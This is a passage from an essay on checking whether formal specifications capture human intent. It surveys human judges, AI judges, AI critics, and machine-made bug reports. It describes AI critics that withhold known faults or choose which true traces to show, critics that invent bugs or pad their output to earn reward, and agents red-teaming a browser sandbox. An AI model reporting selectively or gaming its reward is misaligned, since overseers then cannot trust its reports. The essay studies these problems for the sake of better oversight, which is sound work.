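- with two votes: 1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 19%

Prasad and colleagues started with a threshold of one and found that many participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the threshold to two reduced the share who did so by 27% on average, but it also requires participants to answer more questions. In the LTL study, participants who found the right formula for the nine-candidate problem judged a median of 14 traces. If each judgement had halved the remaining candidates, they would have needed at most four.

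Requiring two votes protects against slips, but not against a consistent misunderstanding. A person who thinks that "exactly once" means "at least once" will misjudge both traces the same way. The rule also can't be applied when two candidates differ on only one behaviour, as the patterns a* and a+ differ only on the empty string. PICK then has to lower its threshold to one vote, so the choice depends on a single judgement. A reader also has to rely on a single judgement when a critic offers only one counterexample.

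### Whose intent were the participants judging?

The participants in these experiments didn't have to know what they themselves wanted. The description for the times problem said that hours and minutes must have two digits, with a leading zero if necessary, so someone who wondered about "7:30" could look up the answer. Prasad and colleagues left out badly worded descriptions because it was unclear how to analyse the answers. The capture-the-flag experiments used winning as a proxy for intent, which Hurley and colleagues acknowledge makes the task a form of verification.

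The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people apply someone else's stated rule to a case. An author reviewing their own specification might do better. The computer's owner knows that the holiday photographs matter more than an old draft, even if no description includes this, and has more reason to be careful than a volunteer paid five dollars. But the owner has no description to consult when the answer isn't obvious, and may never have thought about the case.

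Real requirements leave many such cases open. Mendoza and colleagues had three experts list as many reasonable readings as they could for each requirement in three of their collections. One ventilator requirement had 64. Well-chosen traces can show which of the 64 a particular reviewer has in mind, but another reviewer might choose a different one, and both would have read the requirement correctly.

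Disagreement between reviewers about whether a permitted behaviour is unintended is weak evidence that one of them was careless. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) makes this point about labelling data for machine learning. Vague guidelines lead honest workers to interpret a category differently, and screening out "poor" workers doesn't solve the problem.

People can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this "concept evolution", because a person's idea of a category changes as they label. According to a slide deck on this research, *better machine learning through data*, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's second labels matched their first 81.7% of the time, and six of the nine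 changed their labels significantly.

When a person changes their verdict, a voting rule treats the change as noise. The change may be a slip, but the person may also have learned something from the examples in between, in which case the later verdict is the better guide.

### Does a counterexample reveal intent or help to form it?

Even a perfect AI model would need human judgement, as Prasad and colleagues show with a request for a pattern that matches the countries of North America. The user may not have decided whether to include the Caribbean countries, and there is no official list to settle it. Having a second AI model check the answer doesn't help, because the user still hasn't made the decision.

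If a critic now presents "Barbados", the user will probably give an answer, but they may not have held that view before. In *Who Validates the Validators* (2024), people graded a language model's outputs so that automatic checks could match their preferences. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some before they could work out what their criteria were. Several added criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of.

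Examples can narrow people's ideas as well as extend them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes experts and lay users who wrote further criteria while reviewing a model's outputs. Some themes became less common at this stage, possibly because the outputs made other things seem more important. The examples a critic selects can therefore influence the standard by which people judge those examples.

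Legal philosophers have long argued about the same problem. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule-makers had cars and buses in mind and decided to keep them out for the sake of peace and quiet. Hart argues that they had no settled aim about a child's electric toy car, because they had never weighed children's pleasure against the quiet. Whoever settles that case has to choose between the two, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

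Flores (2012), in *H.L.A. Hart's "The Concept of Law" and the Moderate Indeterminacy Thesis Reconsidered*, objects that Hart gives the decision-maker too much freedom. The law can be settled even where its words are vague, since it may have other ways to determine what they mean. On this view, a judge facing a new case should interpret the existing law and isn't free to legislate.

Each account fits some counterexamples. The user who approved the deletion of an old draft may never have imagined that the agent would go on to delete the photographs. But they don't have to make a new decision when they see the trace, because they introduced approvals so that nothing would be deleted without their agreement. In this case, the counterexample shows that the rule failed to capture an intention the user already had.

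Now suppose that two people share the folder, and one approves deleting a file that the other created. The rule's author was thinking of a single user. The author may have wanted to keep the folder tidy without constant interruptions, or to protect everyone's work, and these purposes never conflicted until now. The author has to choose between them, as in Hart's park example.

A critic's claim about what the authors intended can be true even if they have never considered the case, as with the photographs. For the shared folder, the authors' answer might depend on how the case comes up. An author who first hears about a colleague's forgotten duplicates may let either person approve a deletion, while one who first hears about a colleague's only copy of a thesis may require both to approve. If the answer varies like this, the authors have no settled intention yet, so the critic can't be right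 or wrong about it. The critic should then present the trace as a question, without calling it a fault.

If several authors independently give the same verdict, and still give it a month later, they were probably applying a purpose they already shared. If their verdicts depend on the order of the examples, or they start to discuss what the rule is for, they are probably still forming that purpose. None of the experiments with formal specifications tested this difference, because each had a fixed right answer from the start.

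Once the authors have judged the trace, their verdict can serve as a test for every later version of the rule, whether they discovered their intention or formed it on the spot. They should also be able to change the verdict. For this reason, PICK keeps all the earlier verdicts on screen and continues to count votes for candidates it has already eliminated. If whoever wrote the file rule later hears about the lost thesis and reverses the verdict on shared files, a rule that the earlier vote eliminated can become a candidate again.

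## Can an AI judge intent in place of a person?

The people who wrote a specification may be unavailable, or too busy to judge hundreds of traces. An AI model could judge that many in minutes. People misjudge permitted behaviours often enough that a model could be useful without being perfect. But to measure how often a model is right, researchers need cases where someone has already recorded what was intended.

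### Specifications that a test had refuted

Programming contests keep such records. Agarwal and colleagues built the 581 tasks in *Verus-SpecGym* from problems on Codeforces, a contest website. In each task, an AI agent reads a problem in English and writes a formal specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

Many of the test cases come from "hacks", which are inputs that a competitor submits to try to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. Codeforces first checks whether the input obeys the problem's rules. If it doesn't, the specification should reject it too. If it does, Codeforces runs the program and judges the output, and the specification should accept or reject that input-output pair to match the verdict. The hacks and official tests together provide an average of about 230 checks per problem, and a specification counts as correct only if it passes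 all of them.

For each test case, Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can't prove either, a compiler turns the formula into a Rust program, which is then run. Agarwal and colleagues left out the usual proof that the program matches the formula, because that proof could fail even when the program was good enough for testing. The verdict therefore depends on their compiler, but no AI model has to judge anything.

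One problem is to pair all the whole numbers in a range so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, wrote a specification that required only that each pair include an odd number. For the range 3 to 6, a hacked program had given the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). Codeforces rejected this answer because 3 and 6 are both multiples of 3, but the specification accepted it.

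The hacks affect the scores a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should on 76.6% of the problems, but also rejected everything they should on only 57.8%.

Agarwal and colleagues then had the same model judge 527 of its own specifications. They gave it the problem in English, a few official tests and the specification, and asked it to decide whether the specification was correct.

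| | Passed every test | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved 49 of the 191 specifications that a concrete test had shown to be wrong, or about 26%. It was still useful as a filter: 64% of all specifications passed every test, compared with 86% of those it approved. But about one in seven approved specifications was still faulty. The judge had also written the specifications, so it may have repeated its earlier misunderstandings when judging them.

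The judge may have been wrong to reject the 26 specifications that passed every test, but a finite set of tests can miss a fault, so some of its objections could be right.

The tests' labels are an unusually strong stand-in for intent, because a contest's official verdict settles which answers count as right. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems where its specification was wrong and tests could check its code. Most of these wrong specifications therefore came from trouble stating the requirement formally or noticing that the formal statement was wrong, rather than from misunderstanding the problem.

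### Objections that people would have turned down

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and agree with an objection to something that was fine. Drucker and Mahowald studied this in *The Counterexample Game* (2026), using definitions of 20 ordinary concepts instead of formal specifications. Like a specification, a definition such as "a game is an activity done for fun" includes some things and excludes others. One copy of a model offered a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Because everything was in English, a machine couldn't check even the permission claim.

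The two authors and three philosophy students rated 60 counterexamples, as did Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model that had produced them. The people accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and the model accepted 60%.

Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample, since poker is a game even for someone who isn't having fun. Opus offered children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a later definition, but four of the five people said that this isn't a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists.

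Each of the five people judged all 60 counterexamples, giving 300 comparisons between a person's verdict and Opus's. Opus had accepted the counterexample in 180 of them, and the person rejected it in 96 of those (53%). Opus had rejected it in the other 120, and the person accepted it in only 12 (10%). These raters agreed with Opus's rejections much more often than with its acceptances.

However, the raters are a weaker standard than the Codeforces verdicts. Pairs of raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, and Opus agreed with the majority on 68%. Opus therefore agreed with the majority about as often as the raters agreed with each other, but it accepted counterexamples much more readily.

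Each accepted counterexample leads to a repair, so accepting bad ones leads to unnecessary repairs. In a longer experiment, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after the first two rounds and no better after that. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48% to 9%, and people would probably have accepted even fewer.

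### Translating the specification back into English

A model that has just read the request "remove the front element" may expect the specification to do that and overlook that it removes the last one. To prevent this, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. The first sees only the formal specification and describes in English what it guarantees. The second sees that description and the original request, and decides whether they match.

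In one example, a Dafny program is supposed to remove the front element of an array, but its specification defines the result as a[0..a.Length - 1], which is every element except the last. The first model, which had not seen the request, wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one". The second model could then find the mistake by comparing that English description with the request.

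Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text, written in Dafny and three languages for mathematical proofs (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). They made the faulty pairs by damaging correct ones, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. A judge could do well just by spotting signs of editing, so they included a harmless rewrite, such as an added double negation, in about a third of the pairs. For Dafny and Lean, they used a machine to prove that each rewrite kept the meaning.

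Each score below is the average of two rates, the share of faithful texts that the judge accepted and the share of faulty texts that it rejected. The "list" shows the judge which rewrites are harmless and what kinds of fault to look for.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
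| Back-translation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, with the list | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash sees both texts, with the list | 95.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 95.6 |

Hiding the request from the first model seems to help the judge. When Amster and colleagues showed that model the request, the share of faulty texts the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Despite the higher average, Sonnet caught fewer of the faulty Lean texts with back-translation (88.4%) than with the list alone (95.9%). Its score still rose because it wrongly rejected about 13% of the faithful texts, down from about 30%. Someone who mainly wants to catch faults might therefore prefer the list alone. Sonnet's many wrong rejections also show that not all AI judges are biased towards approval, so a user can't correct for their errors just by discounting approvals.

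Changing the judge helped more than changing the method. Gemini with a single call beat Sonnet with back-translation in all four languages. Adding back-translation to Gemini changed its scores by less than a point. But in that trial the judge was also given the formal text, which had made back-translation less effective with Sonnet, so Gemini might have done better without it.

These scores may overstate how well any judge would do on real mistakes, because negated theorems, which are easy to notice, make up 92% of the faulty Isabelle texts and 83% of the faulty Rocq ones. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Mathesis*, that used Lean statements written by models and labelled by hand. In that study, back-translation had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for showing the judge both texts.

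The study used proofs to help build its test collection, but no step is mechanical when someone uses the tool. The user has to trust one model to describe the specification and another to compare the descriptions. If the first model leaves out a clause, the second can't detect the omission because it isn't given the formula.

### Writing the specification twice

A solver can do the comparison if both texts are formal. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each specification in two languages, and the method accepts the result only if a solver proves them equivalent. As with Shashank's paired translations, the two versions can agree because they share a mistake.

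One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, counting from zero. Of 30 specifications that one model wrote for this task, eight wrongly allowed −1 for any list, and only five were correct. A vote among the 30 would therefore choose the faulty version.

Dai and colleagues try to make the mistakes differ by inventing two small languages for each task. Their program collects ten draft specifications, cuts the formulas into pieces and uses the pieces as vocabulary. A solver picks the cuts so that no draft has the same structure in both languages. For example, one language might express "if p then q" with two pieces, "if p then …" and "q", while the other uses three, "if … then …", "p" and "q". This makes it less likely that the same mistake is easy to make in both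 languages.

The effect on shared mistakes was modest. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share that were wrong in exactly the same way fell from 25% to 22% on HumanEval+, a collection of problems, and from 10% to 6% on LiveCodeBench, a harder collection.

The next table compares the method with voting and with a round trip. In the round trip, a model translates the specification into English and back, and a solver compares the two formal versions. A specification counts as correct if it accepts all the reference answers and catches every faulty program in the test set. The figures are averages over three model settings.

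| Method | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct (%) | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification (%) | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct (%) | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 52 | 73 | 43 | 49 |
| Round trip | 49 | 65 | 28 | 52 |
| Two languages | 60 | 30 | 57 | 9 |

About four in ten of the specifications that the two-language method accepted did not meet this standard, even though a solver had proved that each matched a second version. The solver compares only the formulas, so the user still has to trust the model's reading of the request.

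The method also accepted no specification for 91% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. That rate is reasonable, because only 13% of the tasks had a correct specification among the initial drafts. Voting accepted a specification for 49% of the tasks, so it must have accepted a wrong one for many of them.

Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguity in a task description. Another task is to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it (as "bca" is a rotation of "abc"), appears inside a second word. The description doesn't mention empty words. Of the 22 usable specifications that the model wrote directly, 13 gave "true" for an empty word and two gave "false", so a vote would have produced an answer without anyone noticing the ambiguity. Eight of ten specifications in one invented language gave "false", while all ten in the other gave "true".

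The benchmark counts a specification that gives "false" as wrong because the reference program returns "true", although Dai and colleagues consider both readings plausible. In this case, the useful result is a question to the user about how to treat empty words.

### Asking the model for test cases

One can ask a model for examples that a specification should accept or reject, instead of asking whether the specification is right. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with Alloy, a language for describing structures such as the people and courses at a university. Each test case is a small, complete example. For the requirement "only students can be enrolled in courses", OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a test case in which a professor who isn't a student is enrolled in two courses, and marked it for rejection.

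The study used 43 requirements from four teaching exercises. Each had a hidden reference specification that stood in for intent. GPT-5, given worked examples in its instructions, wrote three positive and three negative tests per requirement. Of the 258 tests, 247 (96%) were valid, meaning they ran, satisfied the earlier requirements and agreed with the reference.

Students had submitted thousands of attempts at these exercises, so Cunha and Macedo could try the tests on real mistakes. One positive and one negative test per requirement missed an average of 38.1% of the wrong specifications. That average fell to 9.9% with three of each and 6.4% with five of each.

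These detection rates cover only the requirements for which every test was valid, 35 of the 43 in the largest trial. In ordinary use, engineers have no reference to show which tests are invalid, and one who trusts an invalid test may wrongly change a correct specification.

The bad tests were also concentrated in a few requirements. Over three runs, each with three positive and three negative tests per requirement, 14 of 774 tests disagreed with the reference. Nine of the 14 were for the requirement "a professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but in the reference, two professors are colleagues only if they teach some course together. Every negative test for this requirement was wrong in all three runs, so repeating the run did not reveal the misreading.

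Students had trouble with the same word. They wrote 312 different wrong specifications for this requirement, more than for any other in the university exercise. Cunha and Macedo defend the reference because a professor in this exercise can also be a student. If every professor were a colleague, professors could never enrol in a course. The argument is good, but it requires thinking about the other rules, and a real author might have wanted the stricter reading.

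Here a machine runs each test against the specification, so the claim about what the specification permits doesn't depend on the model. The claim about what the author intended does come from the model, which marks each test as one the specification should accept or reject. Each mark comes with a concrete case the author can judge, such as one professor taking another's course.

### Ambiguity that no program can always resolve

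Mathematicians face a similar problem when an AI translates a written proof into Lean. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem. They object that it doesn't follow the written proof, so it can't certify the written argument. They take no position on whether that argument is correct.

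They illustrate the problem with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave a chatbot a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the user's proof was still wrong. If an AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, nothing in that process checks whether the translation still follows the original reasoning.

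In the Navier–Stokes paper, one written lemma bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the Lean proof relies on its own version, but it leaves the written lemma unchecked.

The AI model GPT-6 Astra helped document this mismatch. Bastounis and colleagues told it they were concerned about the lemma, and within four minutes it had identified both inequalities and the relevant lines of code. Because the prompt pointed it to the lemma, this isn't evidence that it would have found the mismatch unaided. Still, a reader can check its answer by comparing the two statements.

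AI judges can also miss serious errors. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checks that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. One user went through a book for which Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a translated statement without a serious error. A few forum comments can't establish an error rate for all 26 books, but they show that the AI checks failed badly on at least part of the collection.

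Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't guarantee a match either, because someone would have to check that the new translation is faithful too. The same limit applies to *claimcheck*, which can improve the odds of catching a mismatch but can't certify that there is none.

They also argue that no AI could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For polynomial number e, it defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

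pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. It doesn't exist for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark as it stands. Lean will still accept a translation that uses its standard function for the smallest number in a set, since that function returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation gives rₑ the value 1 and proves the equation for a number that the textbook doesn't define.

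To avoid this, a translator has to know whether nₑ exists. Even for a single n, no program can decide in every case whether such an equation has a solution. This is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. With a device that answered each of these questions instantly, one could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n without a solution, but the search would never end if every n had one.

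Bastounis and colleagues conclude that, with nine or more of the variables x₁, …, xₖ, no program can settle every case, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops). They add that resolving ambiguity can be arbitrarily hard on the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard scale for ranking problems that no program can solve. Informally, they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

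This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but not one that is right about nearly all the texts people write, or one that sometimes answers "I can't tell". The example x₁ + x₂ − n took one line to settle. People have no general method for these equations either, so the result gives no reason to prefer a human translator.

A translator could also leave the question to the reader by writing "if nₑ exists, then …", which is true in every case. This changes the text slightly, because the textbook assumes that nₑ exists, but it makes the unproved assumption explicit.

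The earlier *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) takes a more hopeful view of translating mathematical prose. It discusses a thesis by Ganesalingam that treats ambiguity as a problem of type inference, in which a program works out what kind of object each expression refers to. For example, the bars in |x| mean absolute value if x is a number, and size if x is a set. This method can often find the right meaning of a symbol, but it can't establish in general that a number fitting some description exists, so the paper's hopeful view is compatible with the impossibility result.

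The word "colleagues" and the number rₑ pose different problems. Whoever wrote the rule about professors can say which colleagues they meant, but a model that has only the text may have to guess, however capable it is. The textbook's author may know exactly what they meant by rₑ and still be unable to say whether it exists.

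## What if the critic finds nothing, or chooses what to show?

A critic that shows the trace "approve, delete, delete" proves that the file rule permits it. If the critic reports no fault, it implies that the rule permits every acceptable trace and no others. No single trace can confirm this broader claim, so the report usually comes with nothing to check. The rule may be good, but the critic may also have looked in the wrong places, stopped early or withheld something.

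### When silence carries weight

A critic's failure to find a fault is more informative when the critic states exactly what it searched. Suppose that traces contain only approvals and deletions, and that each deletion is meant to have its own approval. The original file rule permits any trace that starts with an approval. Three such traces have at most two steps: "approve", "approve, approve" and "approve, delete". All three are acceptable, so an exhaustive search up to two steps correctly reports no fault. Four more traces have three steps, and one of them, "approve, delete, delete", has two deletions but only one approval.

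A bound is therefore only as good as the reason for choosing it, and sometimes mathematics supplies that reason. Suppose the authors accept the repaired rule as a reference and compare the original with it. A program checking a trace step by step needs only three memory states for each rule. For the original rule, these are no approval yet, approved, and already broken. For the repaired rule, they are no unused approval, an unused approval, and already broken. If two such rules with m and n memory states disagree on any finite trace, they disagree on one of at most m + n − 2 steps. Here that is four steps, so a search that found no disagreement up to four steps would have proved the rules equivalent.

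A proof of equivalence covers every behaviour, but it carries over any mistake in the reference, as the matching errors in *AuXSpec* showed.

Most critics have neither a meaningful bound nor a reference, so the next best evidence is a log of their failed attempts. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes AI agents that tried to break out of the restricted process where the Firefox browser runs web pages. The logs contained many attempts at a route that outside researchers had used before, and all of them failed because Mozilla had since changed the design to block it. The logs are therefore evidence about this route, whereas an empty report would not have shown whether the agents had tried it.

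### Eighteen planted faults out of twenty

Another way to judge what a critic's silence means is to test the critic on planted faults. Suppose a tester plants one fault in each of twenty good specifications, and the critic finds 18 of the faults. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but with only twenty trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

When the critic finds nothing, the probability that the specification is good depends on both the critic's detection rate and how many specifications were faulty to begin with. If 50 out of 100 specifications are faulty, a critic with a 90% detection rate catches 45 of them and misses five. It also has nothing valid to report about the 50 good ones, so it finds nothing wrong with 55 specifications, five of which (9%) are faulty.

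| Assumption about the 100 specifications | Silent and faulty | Silent in all | Share of silent ones that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty, critic finds 90% | 5 | 55 | 9% |
| 50 faulty, critic finds 68% | 16 | 66 | 24% |
| 90 faulty, critic finds 90% | 9 | 19 | 47% |
| 50 faulty, critic finds 90% of 40 and none of the other 10 | 14 | 64 | 22% |

The last row is the most troublesome. The tester might have planted every fault by deleting a clause or changing a number, while ten of the real specifications might be missing a concept, as the file rule is missing file names. Planting 2,000 faults of the same kind instead of twenty would narrow the confidence interval, but it still wouldn't test whether the critic notices a missing concept. The 90% figure applies to unplanted faults only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

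If the planted faults are all in one large specification, the tester can also estimate how many real faults remain. Say the critic finds 18 of the 20 planted faults and nine real ones. If it finds real faults at the same rate as planted ones, the specification had about ten real faults, so about one remains. But if the critic finds no real faults, this method estimates that there are none, even when it found only two of the 20 planted faults.

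Three small experiments by Zietsman (2026) show how much the kind of fault matters. AI reviewers were given short Python functions, each with one planted bug and no specification. In the first experiment, Claude caught textbook mistakes in all 25 runs. In the second, it caught bugs that break a professional convention in 19 of 25 runs. Its combined rate was 44 of 50, or 88%, close to the imaginary critic's rate. Yet five of the six misses came from a single function, which interpolated interest rates along a straight line where bond markets use logarithms. In all five runs, Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct, so repeating the review would have increased confidence in the function without adding information.

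A different reviewer sometimes helps. In the third experiment, one function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude asserted in every run that the swapped values were the official ones, while Google's Gemini caught the error in every run. But in 20 total runs, none of the four models noticed that a function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's principal diagnosis. Zietsman chose the bugs to test a hypothesis and calls the results directional, so the percentages mean little.

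Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into AI-written code and checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the study's natural errors, which a human had already caught. A critic's score on either set could be a poor predictor of how well it finds faults that nobody has seen.

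### Critics that find more also invent more

Early work on AI critiques concentrated on helping people notice flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that people who read a model's critiques of a summary reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could state the flaws. They found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew, which suggests that a model may leave relevant knowledge out of its critique. Those models are old now, but the distinction is still useful because a user can separately ask a critic that reports no flaws to estimate the probability of one.

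McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, by rewarding it for critiques that a second model scored highly. That model had been trained to predict how contractors ranked critiques. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

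However, it also reported bugs that didn't exist, far more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an explicit choice. Their program generated 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest total of

predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised

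so a larger λ favours longer lists. They didn't know which setting was best for the people reading them. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer inventions.

The same study suggests that people can miss serious problems too. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on training answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had one serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap arises because the critic picked out worse answers, which is itself useful.

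### What the reward teaches

Later work shows that how often a critic finds nothing depends heavily on its training. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to judge its own reasoning as it worked. After learning from examples alone, the model flagged 4% of its answers as wrong when 29% were. Even if every flag was right, it missed at least six of every seven wrong answers, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. With a reward for accurate critiques, the share it flagged rose to 21%.

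Rewarding a critic when another model improves its answer after reading the critique can fail to teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried three versions of this reward with a small model, and none taught that skill effectively. One version led to more corrections of wrong answers but did little to stop critiques from turning right answers into wrong ones. The equivalent for a specification would be a critic that helps fix bad rules but also prompts harmful changes to good ones.

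A critic rewarded for its verdict can also conclude correctly that an answer is wrong but give a false reason. Such critiques often earn the same reward as sound ones because the reasons are hard to check, according to *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026). The paper partly addresses this by having a model revise the answer several times using the critique and adding a reward for how often the revisions succeed.

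Critics trained this way can become good at locating errors, but they may also write much more. In *RefCritic* (2025), one critic's average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) during training, and another's grew from 3,000 to 8,000. A person has to read this output unless the critic makes its point in a form that a machine can check.

If critics were rewarded for confirmed counterexamples, they would get nothing for falsely claiming that a specification permits something. But if each trace brought a separate reward, a critic could collect many rewards for the same fault. The file rule permits "approve" followed by two deletions, three, four and so on, and a critic could submit each of these traces without looking for a second fault.

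### True traces, selectively shown

If a machine confirms every trace a critic offers, even a mistaken or dishonest critic can't make the authors believe that the rule permits something it forbids. But the critic still controls which valid traces they see.

The critic might know of two faults in the file rule: one approval covers any number of deletions, and approving file A allows the agent to delete file B. It reports only the first. The authors then require a fresh approval for each deletion, and the machine confirms that the new rule rejects "approve, delete, delete". Everything the critic said was true, but the rule still permits "approve A, delete B", and the authors may now trust it more than they did before the review.

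A critic can also push a specification in one direction by choosing what to report. If it reports only traces where the rule seems too permissive, the authors will keep tightening the rule and may never hear about the user who has to approve two hundred deletions one at a time.

The order and number of traces matter because reviewers tire. If a reviewer has time for 20 of 200 traces and one of them is serious, a random order gives a 10% chance of seeing it. A critic that chooses the order can reduce that chance to zero. After each repair, a program can easily rerun the remaining traces and drop those that the new rule handles as intended, so the reviewer has to judge only one of a hundred variants of the same fault. Shuffling the rest stops the critic from controlling the order, but neither step recovers a trace that the critic never submitted.

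The critic can also give whichever explanation of a trace suits it. For example, "approve, delete, delete" fits both the lost holiday photographs and a harmless retry. The authors can ask for the most innocent and the most harmful explanations that fit the trace, preferably from someone other than the critic.

With a prose objection, all these risks remain, and the reader must also trust the content, which can be persuasive even when it is false. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an AI scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In one finding, the AI warned of a vulnerability and recommended replacing the code that avoided it, so following the advice would have created the vulnerability.

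### An opponent for the critic

Debate is one proposed answer to selective reporting. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions before a judge, and each has a reason to point out what the other omits. In a dispute over a specification, the opponent could produce the missing trace and a machine could confirm it. This works only if the opponent knows about the fault, and models often miss the same things, as all four did with the medical codes.

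The evidence on judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that prior knowledge wouldn't count as an effect of debating. Human judges corrected themselves, but weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068, which could be chance). The paper also warns that advanced systems may learn to exploit a judge's existing beliefs and biases. A checked trace limits this because rhetoric can't change whether the rule permits the trace, but appeals to the judge's biases can still affect whether the trace looks harmful.

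### Bug reports from machines

Open-source maintainers have already received a flood of AI objections. The reports they received concern programs rather than specifications, but they contain the same two claims, that the software does something and that it shouldn't.

At curl, more than 15% of security reports used to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, Computer Weekly reports, and Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, complained that it took longer even to establish whether a report was true. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, mentions a 736-line report. He asked people to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports.

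The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By April, junk reports had largely disappeared and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had passed its 2024 level, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). But the project also changed its reporting platform twice and AI models improved within the same few months, so this wasn't a test of requiring reproducible cases.

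Mozilla offers better evidence. In its early experiments, models such as GPT-4 read risky code and listed vulnerabilities, but they raised too many false alarms for the method to be used widely. In its newer system, agents write and run a test case for each suspected vulnerability and discard the ones they can't reproduce. With Claude Mythos Preview, this system led to 271 security fixes in one Firefox release. Mozilla credits better models as well as the new system, so the test cases don't explain all of the improvement.

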